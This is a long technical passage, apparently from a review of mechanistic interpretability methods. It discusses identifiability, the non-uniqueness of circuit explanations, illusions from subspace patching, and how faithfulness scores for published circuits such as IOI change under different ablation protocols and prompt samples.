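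An *equivalence class* is a set of hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so they are equivalent until a magnet is available to test them.

An estimand is *identifiable* up to an equivalence class if it has the same value for every hypothesis in the class and different values for different classes. Estimating it then shows which class contains the true hypothesis, but not which member it is.

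In an invented example, researchers study two groups of attention heads, A and B. They patch A with its activations from a refused prompt, and the refusal rate rises by 40 percentage points. Three hypotheses make the following predictions.

| Hypothesis | Patching A | Ablating A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A is the only route to refusal | Refusal rises | Refusal disappears |
| A and B are separate routes, and either is enough | Refusal rises | Refusal remains, through B |
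| A plays no part | No change | No change |

Patching rules out the last hypothesis, but its result is consistent with both of the first two. Running 10,000 more prompts would estimate the 40-point effect more precisely but would not distinguish between those two hypotheses, whereas ablating A would. Non-identifiability therefore differs from sampling noise in a faithfulness score, which more data reduces.

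### Assumptions behind four methods

When no available experiment can separate the rival explanations, the causal claim rests on identification assumptions. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) list the common assumptions for four methods. They found no section devoted to stating such assumptions in the papers they audited. Two of the four methods are sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Causal abstraction tests whether a network's internal states respond to interventions the same way as the variables of a simple algorithm.

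| Method | What must hold for a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover every causal pathway. Patching doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that is normally inactive. The output measure captures the behaviour in question. |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own units of representation and not an arbitrary rotation of them. No feature splits into simpler ones, each stands for one concept, and none that matters causally is missing. |
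| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm survives intervention. The search has found a real match and not a statistical artefact. |
| Probing with ablation | The concept sits in single neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that concept and nothing else. |

A method can score well while one of its assumptions is false. Autoencoders show this most clearly. An autoencoder turns an activation *x* into features with an encoder *r* and reconstructs it with a decoder *q*. Its reconstruction error is

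‖ *x* − *q*(*r*(*x*)) ‖².

If *a* is any invertible transformation, such as a rotation, we can replace the encoder *r* with *a*⁻¹∘*r* and the decoder *q* with *q*∘*a*. The two changes cancel, so the error stays the same, but the features are different. If one solution has a feature for speech and another for music, an equally accurate solution may have two features that each mix speech with music. Training a sparse autoencoder also penalizes using many features at once, which rules out many of these mixtures, but Joshi and colleagues point out that several sparse solutions can still do about equally well.

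There is some evidence that this happens in practice. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. If the features were the model's own units, the set of features found should not depend so heavily on the size a researcher picked, although the smaller autoencoder may have lacked the capacity to represent them all.

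Researchers can sometimes prove that features are identifiable, but these proofs also rely on assumptions. Joshi and colleagues describe one method that trains on pairs of texts that differ in a few concepts. It provably recovers those concepts, up to their order and scale, if they vary separately in the data. If sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

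In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained networks with a handful of neurons on Boolean functions, then searched the possible explanations for all that achieved a perfect score. Researchers can list every rival explanation for a network this small, but not for a language model.

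They tested two strategies. In the one they call "where-then-what", researchers look for a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is perfect if it gives the model's answer on every input when the rest of the network is deleted. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron in the circuit, and it is consistent if each neuron's activations can be divided into "0" and "1" in a way that matches its gate.

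In the other strategy, "what-then-where", researchers propose an algorithm and then look for neurons that carry its intermediate variables. They grade the match by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). To compute it for one variable, they run the algorithm on a source input, record the variable's value, and insert that value while the algorithm runs on a base input. They do the same in the network with the neurons that supposedly hold the variable, and compare the two outputs. With *n* possible inputs,

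IIA = (1 / *n*²) · Σ [ network's output = algorithm's output ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of base and source, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

Their main example is a network trained on XOR, a function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

| What the researchers want to know | Perfect score | Number found |
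|---|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR? | No errors when run alone | 85 circuits |
| Which gates does the circuit use? | Consistent with all activations | 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Which algorithm does the network run? | IIA of 1 | Both of the algorithms tested |
| Where does the network run it? | IIA of 1 | 159 minimal mappings for the two algorithms together |

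Altogether that makes 45,702 explanations with perfect scores, and Méloux and colleagues say that most are incompatible with one another.

A second XOR network had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. The paper lists all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits, and the first two illustrate what "incompatible" means here. In both, the first hidden layer computes NAND (not both inputs) and NOR (neither input). In the next layer, neuron *P* computes "if NAND then NOR" and neuron *Q* computes "NAND or NOR". The interpretations differ only in the output neuron, which computes "not *P*" in one and "*Q* and not *P*" in the other. The table below shows what each interpretation predicts.

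| Input | *P* | *Q* | "not *P*" | "*Q* and not *P*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None (forced by intervention) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both accounts give XOR on every input, but *Q* affects the answer only in the second. Running the network on its normal inputs can't distinguish the accounts, because *P* and *Q* are never both 0, but an intervention can. A researcher could run the network on the input 0, 1, replace *Q* with its value from 1, 1, and see whether the output stays at 1 or drops to 0.

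Some of the 114,230 interpretations therefore pass the consistency check only because it is limited to states that the network's inputs produce. Interventions would rule these out, but might still leave more than one interpretation. The IIA search used interventions and still found perfect matches for two algorithms in many places. An IIA of 1 is not a very demanding standard in so small a case, because XOR has four inputs and the score for each variable is based on 16 pairs.

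Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four functions. Using sparsity to pick the simplest explanation didn't single one out either.

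The raw counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit creates a second perfect circuit but not a rival explanation. It is also unclear how far the result extends to language models. Testing on thousands of varied prompts excludes many more explanations than testing on four inputs, but language models have vastly more candidate circuits, and researchers accept scores well below perfect. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why, which seems fair.

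### A direction that switches on a dormant pathway

The toy networks show that several explanations can pass the same test. In a real network, patching can also create the effect it seems to reveal by switching on an inactive pathway, which Lin and Liu assume does not happen.

Subspace patching replaces a model's activation only along certain directions. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda described how this can produce what they called an interpretability illusion. Patching along a direction can activate a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally doesn't, and an explanation based on the result then misrepresents the mechanism.

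A network with two neurons shows how. Suppose neuron 1 is −1 or +1 depending on some feature of the prompt, but its value has no effect on the next layer. Neuron 2 is always 0 on ordinary prompts, but the next layer adds its value to the output. The base prompt gives the activations (−1, 0) and the source prompt gives (+1, 0).

Replacing both neurons with their source values gives (+1, 0). Neuron 2 is still 0, so the output doesn't change. Now patch only along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is to add the part of the difference between source and base that lies along *v*:

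(−1, 0) + [ (2, 0) · *v* ] *v* = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Neuron 2 is now 1 and the output changes, even though swapping the whole state has no effect. This happens because the diagonal *v* combines a neuron that carries the information but has no influence on the output with a neuron that has influence but never carries the information. A researcher who saw only the subspace result would wrongly conclude that the network stores the feature along *v* and uses it.

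An automated search can find such directions because it selects whatever changes the output most reliably. Distributed alignment search (DAS), for example, uses gradient descent to find directions that give a high IIA. According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues also found that activating an orthogonal direction in the same subspace produced the same change in behaviour, so the effect wasn't specific to the proposed feature direction.

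One argument in a 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues, as Méloux and colleagues recount it, is that an explanation found by DAS still allows people to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour. This is a good defence of a claim about intervention, since patching along the diagonal in the two-neuron network does control the output, but it doesn't show that the network ordinarily computes its answer along that direction. Méloux and colleagues consider the dispute resolved once each side says what its explanation is for. Even then, the claim about the mechanism needs other evidence. Patching the whole component as well is a useful check. If that has no effect while patching a subspace inside it does, a dormant pathway is a likely reason.

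### When the map does the work

DAS looks for straight directions in activation space, but nothing guarantees that a network stores the algorithm's variables along straight lines. A search can also allow nonlinear maps between activations and variables, but Sutter and colleagues found in 2025 that this freedom can make the score meaningless. With unconstrained nonlinear maps, they reached near-perfect IIA on untrained models, which have random weights and have learned no algorithm.

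A rough argument makes this less surprising. Even a random network is likely to give different activations for different prompts. A flexible enough map can recover the prompt from the activations, run the algorithm itself, and translate the result into activations that make the network give the required answer. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than a code for the inputs. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites the same work's theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, any circuit qualifies as an implementation of the proposed algorithm if researchers allow every possible map.

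A paper that reports an IIA score therefore has to describe the maps the search could use. Scoring an untrained copy of the network with the same maps would show how much of the result the maps can produce alone. Restricting the search to linear maps makes a high score more informative, but it assumes that the model encodes its variables linearly. It also doesn't prevent the dormant-pathway problem, which arose with a single linear direction.

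### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Multiple circuits would be less of a problem if they were different samples of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports this view with language models much larger than the networks of Méloux and colleagues. In the copying task, a model saw a sequence such as "A B C D", then other tokens, then "A B C", and had to continue with "D". The researchers drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a control set that followed natural frequencies. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections that make little difference to the output. They ran it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which produced 75 circuits.

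In the largest model, two circuits from different token-frequency bands shared on average only 37% of the edges that appeared in either. But two runs on the same band shared only 39%, so the low overlap between bands is little evidence of separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

The researchers then tested whether the differences had any function. They added the edges found for just one band to the edges common to all conditions and measured accuracy. The added edges raised accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest. The paper calls this pattern "phantom specialization". A smaller test on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

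A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer, with a cue at the start indicating which rule applied. In six of these models, they first confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and recall on MLPs. When they then applied the same pipeline, moving edges between the two conditions gave hardly any benefit (−6% on average, compared with 81% or more in the main experiment).

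This is good evidence that a difference in edges doesn't imply a difference in mechanism. The paper also shows why researchers can miss the multiplicity. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in it. For the edges common to all conditions, accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher under this looser test than under one that kept only the selected edges.

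The evidence that the circuits share *one* mechanism is weaker. They can replace one another, but equal performance doesn't establish that two circuits reach the answer by the same steps. The 85 XOR circuits can also replace one another, since they all give the right answer on every input, yet many of them support conflicting accounts of the gates.

The researchers also ran a more direct test, moving a model's internal state at the last token from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In all models but the smallest, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and whether the bands matched made almost no difference. But this result comes from whichever layer worked best, which was always late in the network, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the state may already contain the answer, in which case the swap would succeed however the model had arrived at it.

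The paper's conclusion is more cautious than its title. It distinguishes between an unstable search, several minimal circuits with the same function, and a model with independent routes. The results directly support the first two but are only consistent with the third. The paper warns against assuming that a single discovered circuit uniquely identifies the mechanism. Its circuits also don't specify the token positions at which an edge is used, so it could have missed differences at that level.

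### Equivalence at a chosen level of abstraction

Two explanations may also differ only in unimportant details. For example, suppose two programs check a list for missing numbers, but one first sorts it in ascending order and the other in descending order. They are different algorithms when described line by line, but the same algorithm when described as "sort, then check". Sun and Toneva try to make this precise by defining interpretations only relative to a chosen level of abstraction, and treating two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

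Their method compares two models without first interpreting either. It makes variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit, since those changes should leave the interpretation intact. It checks whether a variant's internal representations resemble its parent's more than they resemble the other model's. The resulting score, called congruity, is 0 if they always do and close to 1 if they don't.

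Sun and Toneva tested this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every integer from 1 to 10. They hard-coded six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 models for each. The sorting algorithms had an average congruity of 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 with the counting algorithms. For indirect object identification, they compared models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Average congruity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 within one and 0.92 within the other, which fits earlier reports that the two families use different circuits.

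Some of the incompatible explanations in the XOR experiments would presumably be equivalent at a coarser level of description, but the level has to be informative. An explanation at the coarsest level describes only which outputs the model produces for these inputs, so all working circuits are equivalent, while at the finest level the explanation is the circuit itself and no two different circuits are equivalent. A researcher who chooses the level after seeing which explanations conflict can make almost any conflict disappear.

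Choosing a level also doesn't reconcile explanations that contradict each other at that level. For example, a model either sorts or counts, and *Q* either affects the XOR output or doesn't. In a pretrained model, congruity also depends on an assumption from circuit research, because the variants are valid only if the altered components play no part in the behaviour.

### The pragmatic view

Researchers may not need a unique mechanism. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues cite as theories that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues summarise it, researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judge methods by their results on those tasks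 instead of by internal measures such as reconstruction error.

Much of the field's practical success supports this. Joshi and colleagues themselves mention steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that reliably induce refusal, and concepts extracted from a chess program that helped grandmasters improve. Both were useful without proof that either was the only correct description of the network.

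They respond that the pragmatic view still depends on identifiability, which it is meant to avoid. Success on a proxy task is informative about the goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. They point to methods that worked in one setting and failed in another, including edits to a model's knowledge that reverted when someone paraphrased the question, and probes on sparse-autoencoder features that failed on data unlike their training data.

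The rebuttal is persuasive when people use a method outside the conditions in which they tested it, as they must to catch a jailbreak that nobody has written yet. It is less persuasive when they can test the method directly on the cases that matter. For example, people don't need a theory of spam to rely on a filter that has passed a large, representative test, as long as new spam resembles the spam in the test.

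The rebuttal doesn't require a unique mechanism either. If all the explanations that remain after testing predict the same result in the new setting, it doesn't matter which is true. Joshi and colleagues accept something close to this when they match the strength of identification to the use. Knowing the subspace that holds a group of related concepts may be enough to steer a model, but editing one fact without changing its neighbours requires identifying the individual element. So the two sides disagree less than it seems. The pragmatic view gives a good reason not to demand uniqueness for its own sake, but it provides no evidence for a paper's claim that a mechanism is unique.

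### Which causal sentence the evidence supports

The table applies this to refusal. Each sentence in the middle column includes an intervention or a condition, and the claim is unsupported without that part.

| Evidence | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer | "Refusal is decodable from this layer." | "The model uses this layer to decide whether to refuse." |
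| Patching or steering raises the refusal rate | "Setting these activations to these values increases refusal on these prompts." | "The model represents refusal here." |
| Ablating a component lowers the refusal rate | "With this replacement signal, the model refuses less often on these prompts." | "The model can refuse only through this component." |
| Rerunning one prompt with a changed activation produces a refusal | "On this prompt, with later components free to respond, the change would have caused a refusal." | "The change would cause refusals on other prompts." |
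| A circuit run alone refuses when the full model does | "This circuit is enough when everything outside it is ablated in this way." | "This is the refusal mechanism." |
| An algorithm has high IIA | "Under this class of maps, the network responds to swaps as the algorithm does." | "The network runs this algorithm." |
| Different circuits work equally well across conditions | "The differences between these circuits hardly affect the output." | "These circuits carry out the same steps." |

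Combining methods supports stronger claims. If patching a component produces refusal and ablating it removes refusal, the component is sufficient and necessary for refusal on those prompts under those two interventions. If an algorithm scores well while its rivals and an untrained network score poorly under the same maps, the result favours that algorithm over those rivals.

Calling an explanation "the mechanism" requires the most evidence, because it implies that the explanation is unique. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers who claim uniqueness to rule out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms. A researcher would have to specify the candidate explanations and their level of abstraction, then find an intervention whose effect only one of them predicts correctly. The forced state of *P* and *Q* would distinguish the two accounts of XOR in this way.

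## How published circuits score when the measurement changes

Miller and colleagues rescored three published circuits, varying more parts of the protocol than Zhang and Nanda had in a similar earlier study. They identified six choices that go into every faithfulness score. Researchers decide how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, which values to insert, and whether to treat token positions separately. They also decide whether to destroy a clean signal or restore one in a corrupted run, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made all six choices the same way.

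### The IOI circuit under other protocols

Wang and colleagues described their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) as a set of connections between heads at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating the heads outside it. Information could still pass between heads in the circuit over connections that the circuit leaves out, so the 87% is a score for the heads rather than the connections. Miller and colleagues scored the connections by ablating every edge outside the circuit, and then varied other parts of the protocol.

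| Change to the protocol or prompts | Effect on the share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Much higher |
| Insert values from one other prompt instead of averages | Lower, though the drop is statistically significant only when ablating heads |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | Steadily higher |
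| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other name order |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | Much higher |

With edges ablated and token positions kept separate, the median score was well over 100%. The paper reports a typical score close to 150% and describes this as concerning because the protocol is the one that best matches what Wang and colleagues proposed.

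Two other circuits were just as sensitive. The Docstring circuit completes parameter names in Python documentation, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. When Miller and colleagues ablated its edges, it scored far better with average values as replacements than with values from another prompt. The Sports Players circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they took the replacement values from another athlete's prompt. That athlete always played a different sport, so the inserted values pointed to a wrong answer. Average values don't point to any one sport, and ablating the whole model with them left accuracy near 33%, the rate expected from guessing.

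### How part of a model can outscore the whole

A circuit scores above 100% when the ablation removes more opposition to the right answer than support for it. Suppose effects are additive, and some of a model's connections raise the logit difference by 5.5 while others lower it by 2.0, for a total of 3.5. A circuit that keeps 5.0 of the support but only 0.5 of the opposition has a logit difference of 4.5, or 129% of the model's. The IOI circuit reached 114% in this way without its negative name movers. Edge ablation can also raise the score above 100% without removing a head, by cutting the connections through which that head opposes the right answer.

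Testing edges can raise or lower a score. In the copying task of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edge test gave much lower scores because it cut connections that helped the model. In the IOI circuit, the unlisted connections evidently reduce the logit difference overall, so cutting them raises it.

Search algorithms can produce very high scores if they favour helpful edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) report results for a standard algorithm under the two aims described earlier, high performance and close resemblance to the model. Both scores summarise circuits of many sizes, and circuits that matched the model at every size would have a performance score of about 1. When the algorithm ranked edges by how much they helped, its performance score on IOI was 2.49 for GPT-2 Small and 5.62 for Gemma-2. When it ranked edges by the size of their effect,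 helpful or harmful, the distance from the model was only 0.03 for GPT-2 Small and 0.07 for Gemma-2. A performance score of 5.62 is a success if the aim is to find helpful parts, but the set of circuits behaves very unlike the model.

### What each protocol tests

Changing the protocol often changes the claim that the score bears on.

| What the researcher does | Claim under test |
|---|---|
| Ablates heads outside the circuit | These heads are enough if they can use any connection among themselves. |
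| Ablates edges outside the circuit | These connections are enough. |
| Keeps token positions separate | The circuit is enough at the positions it names. |
| Inserts zeros | The circuit also supplies whatever all the prompts have in common. |
| Inserts averages over similar prompts | The circuit supplies what varies between the prompts. |
| Inserts values from one other prompt | The circuit outweighs signals that may favour another answer. |

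Every prompt in the IOI task calls for a name. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to those who only want to know how the model selects between names.

Miller and colleagues show that the ablation method can change which edges belong in a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its values with zeros removes the positions, so the edge has to be in the circuit, but replacing them with values from another input changes nothing, so the edge can be left out. Earlier researchers had graded three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms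 used values from other inputs, and none recovered it fully. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three algorithms work on edges, each recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

From this they conclude that the optimal circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until someone specifies the ablation and the output measure. That is hard to dispute if "optimal" means "highest-scoring", but it doesn't imply that there is no fact about how the model works. Both circuits for the compiled model accurately describe the same program and differ only in whether passing along the positions counts as part of the task.

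Differences between tasks also don't explain all of the IOI results. Averaging over 20 reference prompts instead of 100 keeps the task the same but gives a noisier average, which may happen to favour a wrong name. If a circuit proposed for both orders of names scores worse on one, it may be missing something. Miller and colleagues add that Wang and colleagues might have found a different algorithm if they had used another protocol. This is plausible, but Miller's group rescored the IOI circuit without repeating the search for it.

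### Optimal ablation as a standard

One response is to look for a replacement value that researchers don't have to choose. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by asking how well the model could have done without a given component. They point out that ablation can harm a model in two ways. *Deletion* removes information about the current prompt, and only this harm shows what the component contributed. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later components in a state that never occurred in training.

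To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*( *M*ₐ(*x*), *M*(*x*) ).

*M*(*x*) is the model's output on prompt *x*, *M*ₐ(*x*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and *L* measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the current prompt can have a lower average *L* than the best fixed value of *a*. If inserting one value gives an average loss of 0.8 and inserting another gives 0.4, choosing between them with equal probability gives 0.6, which is worse than always inserting the second. The same argument applies to zero ablation, mean ablation, and resampling from unrelated prompts.

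For the median component of GPT-2 Small on IOI, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the remaining damage under those three methods was spoofing. For circuits of 1,000 edges, each optimised for its own kind of ablation, the loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

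Li and Janson also argue that their method is fairer to circuits found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual IOI circuit's. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits from an automated search had losses 84% to 85% lower than the manual circuit's. Li and Janson take the manual circuit to contain the important parts, so they attribute the larger gap to spoofing. But these scores are supposed to test, among other things, whether the manual circuit is right. A fitted constant could also narrow the gap by compensating for something a weaker circuit lacks.

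Optimal ablation doesn't settle the choice of protocol either, because two papers can both report using it and insert different values. The best constant depends on the prompts, on the measure *L* and on which other components are ablated. Li and Janson fit their constants together with the circuit to match the full model's predictions, and use one per component, although they could have fitted one per edge. *MIB* instead computes one per component before the search, minimising the error in predicting the task's text, and then keeps these values fixed. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain under optimal ablation.

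### Averages that hide failures

Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Miller and colleagues also computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. Three invented prompts show how far apart the results can be.

| Prompt | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |
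| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 150% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |

The ratio of the averages is 8.0 / 8.1, or 99%, while the average of the percentages is 392%. The ratio is close to 100% even though the circuit isn't close to the model on any of the prompts. The 392% comes mostly from the third prompt, where the circuit's error is smallest, at 0.9.

The real IOI scores had both problems. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, and even the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue that the extreme values are largely harmless. They measured how far normalised faithfulness was from 1 on single prompts, and searched for a separate circuit for each prompt to rule out averaging across prompts as the cause. On one subject–verb agreement prompt, the distance was 0.27 with 31 edges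 but rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Very large distances mostly occurred where the model's own effect was close to zero, as in the third row of the table. On those prompts, the gap before dividing by that effect tended to be smaller.

Dividing by a tiny number is a good explanation for scores in the thousands of percent, but it doesn't explain the ordinary spread, which is still a problem. A circuit that recovers 25% on one prompt and 150% on the next differs substantially from the model on both.

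A measure without a denominator avoids the problem. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for a circuit's worst failures by pairing each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computing the KL divergence between model and circuit for all one million pairs. It tested circuits for three tasks this way: IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

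| Circuit | Mean KL divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Many of the worst IOI cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in these contexts, but did not identify them. In seven of the ten worst Docstring cases, the same corrupted prompt led the circuit to predict a parameter called "file", which wasn't in the clean prompt. Greater-Than failed more predictably, when the clean year was late in its century and the corrupted year was early. Even in the ten worst Greater-Than cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

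These tests were harsher than the original ones because a clean prompt and its corrupted partner could differ in the object and the place as well as the names. In the original IOI data, they differed only in the names. Some of the divergence may therefore come from spoofing rather than from anything missing in the circuit. The circuit still fails on ordinary sentences, though, and an average of 87% would not have shown this.

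Random sampling can also bound how often large failures occur. Researchers can use a slightly higher percentile of their sample, such as the 96th, as an upper bound on the true 95th percentile. With 1,282 independent pairs, this bound holds with 95% probability. They need 31,236 independent pairs to bound the 99.9th percentile with the sample's 99.95th at 99.9% probability. The million pairs were not independent, since each prompt appeared in 1,000 of them, and the authors suggest treating them as only 1,000. No sample of this kind bounds the maximum, so a rarer and worse failure could always remain.

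### How much the circuit itself moves

So far the circuit has stayed fixed while the test changed, but with automated searches, a new sample of prompts can also produce a different circuit. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) therefore treat a discovered circuit as a statistical estimate. Most of their experiments use EAP-IG, which uses gradients at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs to estimate the effect of patching each edge. EAP-IG then averages these estimates over the prompts, and the highest-scoring edges form the circuit.

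The edge effects being averaged vary from prompt to prompt. When Méloux, Portet and Peyrard patched each edge of GPT-2 Small and measured its exact effect, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a simpler relative of EAP-IG, it often exceeded the mean. Nikankin and colleagues scored edges on ten samples of prompts and found that, for GPT-2 Small on IOI, 9.1% of edges helped the answer in some samples and hurt it in others.

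Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original prompts. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Across GPT-2 Small, two versions of Llama-3.2-1B and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.561, and the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. With newly generated prompts, overlap rose to 0.790 and disagreement with the full model fell to 30%. With paraphrased prompts, overlap was 0.799 and disagreement was 15%.

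Resampling the same prompts disturbed the circuits more than rewording them did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in wording. But the comparison is imperfect because a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information than a new dataset of the same size. The paraphrase figures also omit subject–verb agreement, on which circuits for one of the Llama models had errors of 73% to 76%.

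The selected edges also depend on the search settings. On Greater-Than, two configurations for the instruction-tuned Llama model gave circuits with almost the same error, 19% and 20%, but an overlap of 0.086. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared just three. On IOI, the lowest overlap was 0.071, or one shared edge between circuits of six and nine edges. These IOI circuits are weak evidence about a stable mechanism, because they disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. When the researchers corrupted inputs with random noise, the selected edges also varied with the amount of noise.

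Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose an average bootstrap overlap of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their own average is well below that. Some of the instability comes from the estimator, EAP-IG, and a better one can reduce it. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the way. If an activation rises from 0 to 1 while the gradient is 2, then stays at 1 while the gradient is 0, EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient, which gives 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2, the activation's actual contribution. On new samples from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

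A better estimator doesn't help when the prompts really use different edges. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts and compared them across sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups, and the circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. They conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, since people can phrase it in countless ways.

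This seems to conflict with the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, but that figure comes from other tasks and from circuits averaged over whole datasets. The conclusion also relies mainly on which edges were selected, and circuits with different edges can be interchangeable, as they were in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. However, Wu and colleagues report a case in which using one sample's circuit to encourage plural verbs on another sample encouraged singular verbs instead. Testing each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how common this is.

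### Statements that survive a change of protocol

The 87% figure is valid for one experiment. When researchers replace the heads outside the circuit with their averages over a stated number of reference prompts, the circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference on these sentences. This result does not justify the claim that "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour", because the score can exceed 100% when researchers test the connections that the circuit specifies.

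A circuit can be necessary for a task without being sufficient for it. The Sports Players circuit scored 0% on its own when the rest of the model received activations from a prompt about another athlete. Yet ablating the circuit destroyed performance with either kind of replacement value. This supports the more modest claim its authors cared about, that they had found where the model recalls the sport.

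Some relative claims also hold when the measurement changes, though the size of the difference may change. An automated search found circuits with lower loss than the manual IOI circuit under all four ablations that Li and Janson compared, but the reduction was 29% under one and about 85% under the others. The search optimised a different circuit for each ablation, so the result shows that a better-scoring circuit exists for each one, not that the same circuit scores better under all four. The ranking of two fixed circuits of equal size can reverse when the measurement changes.

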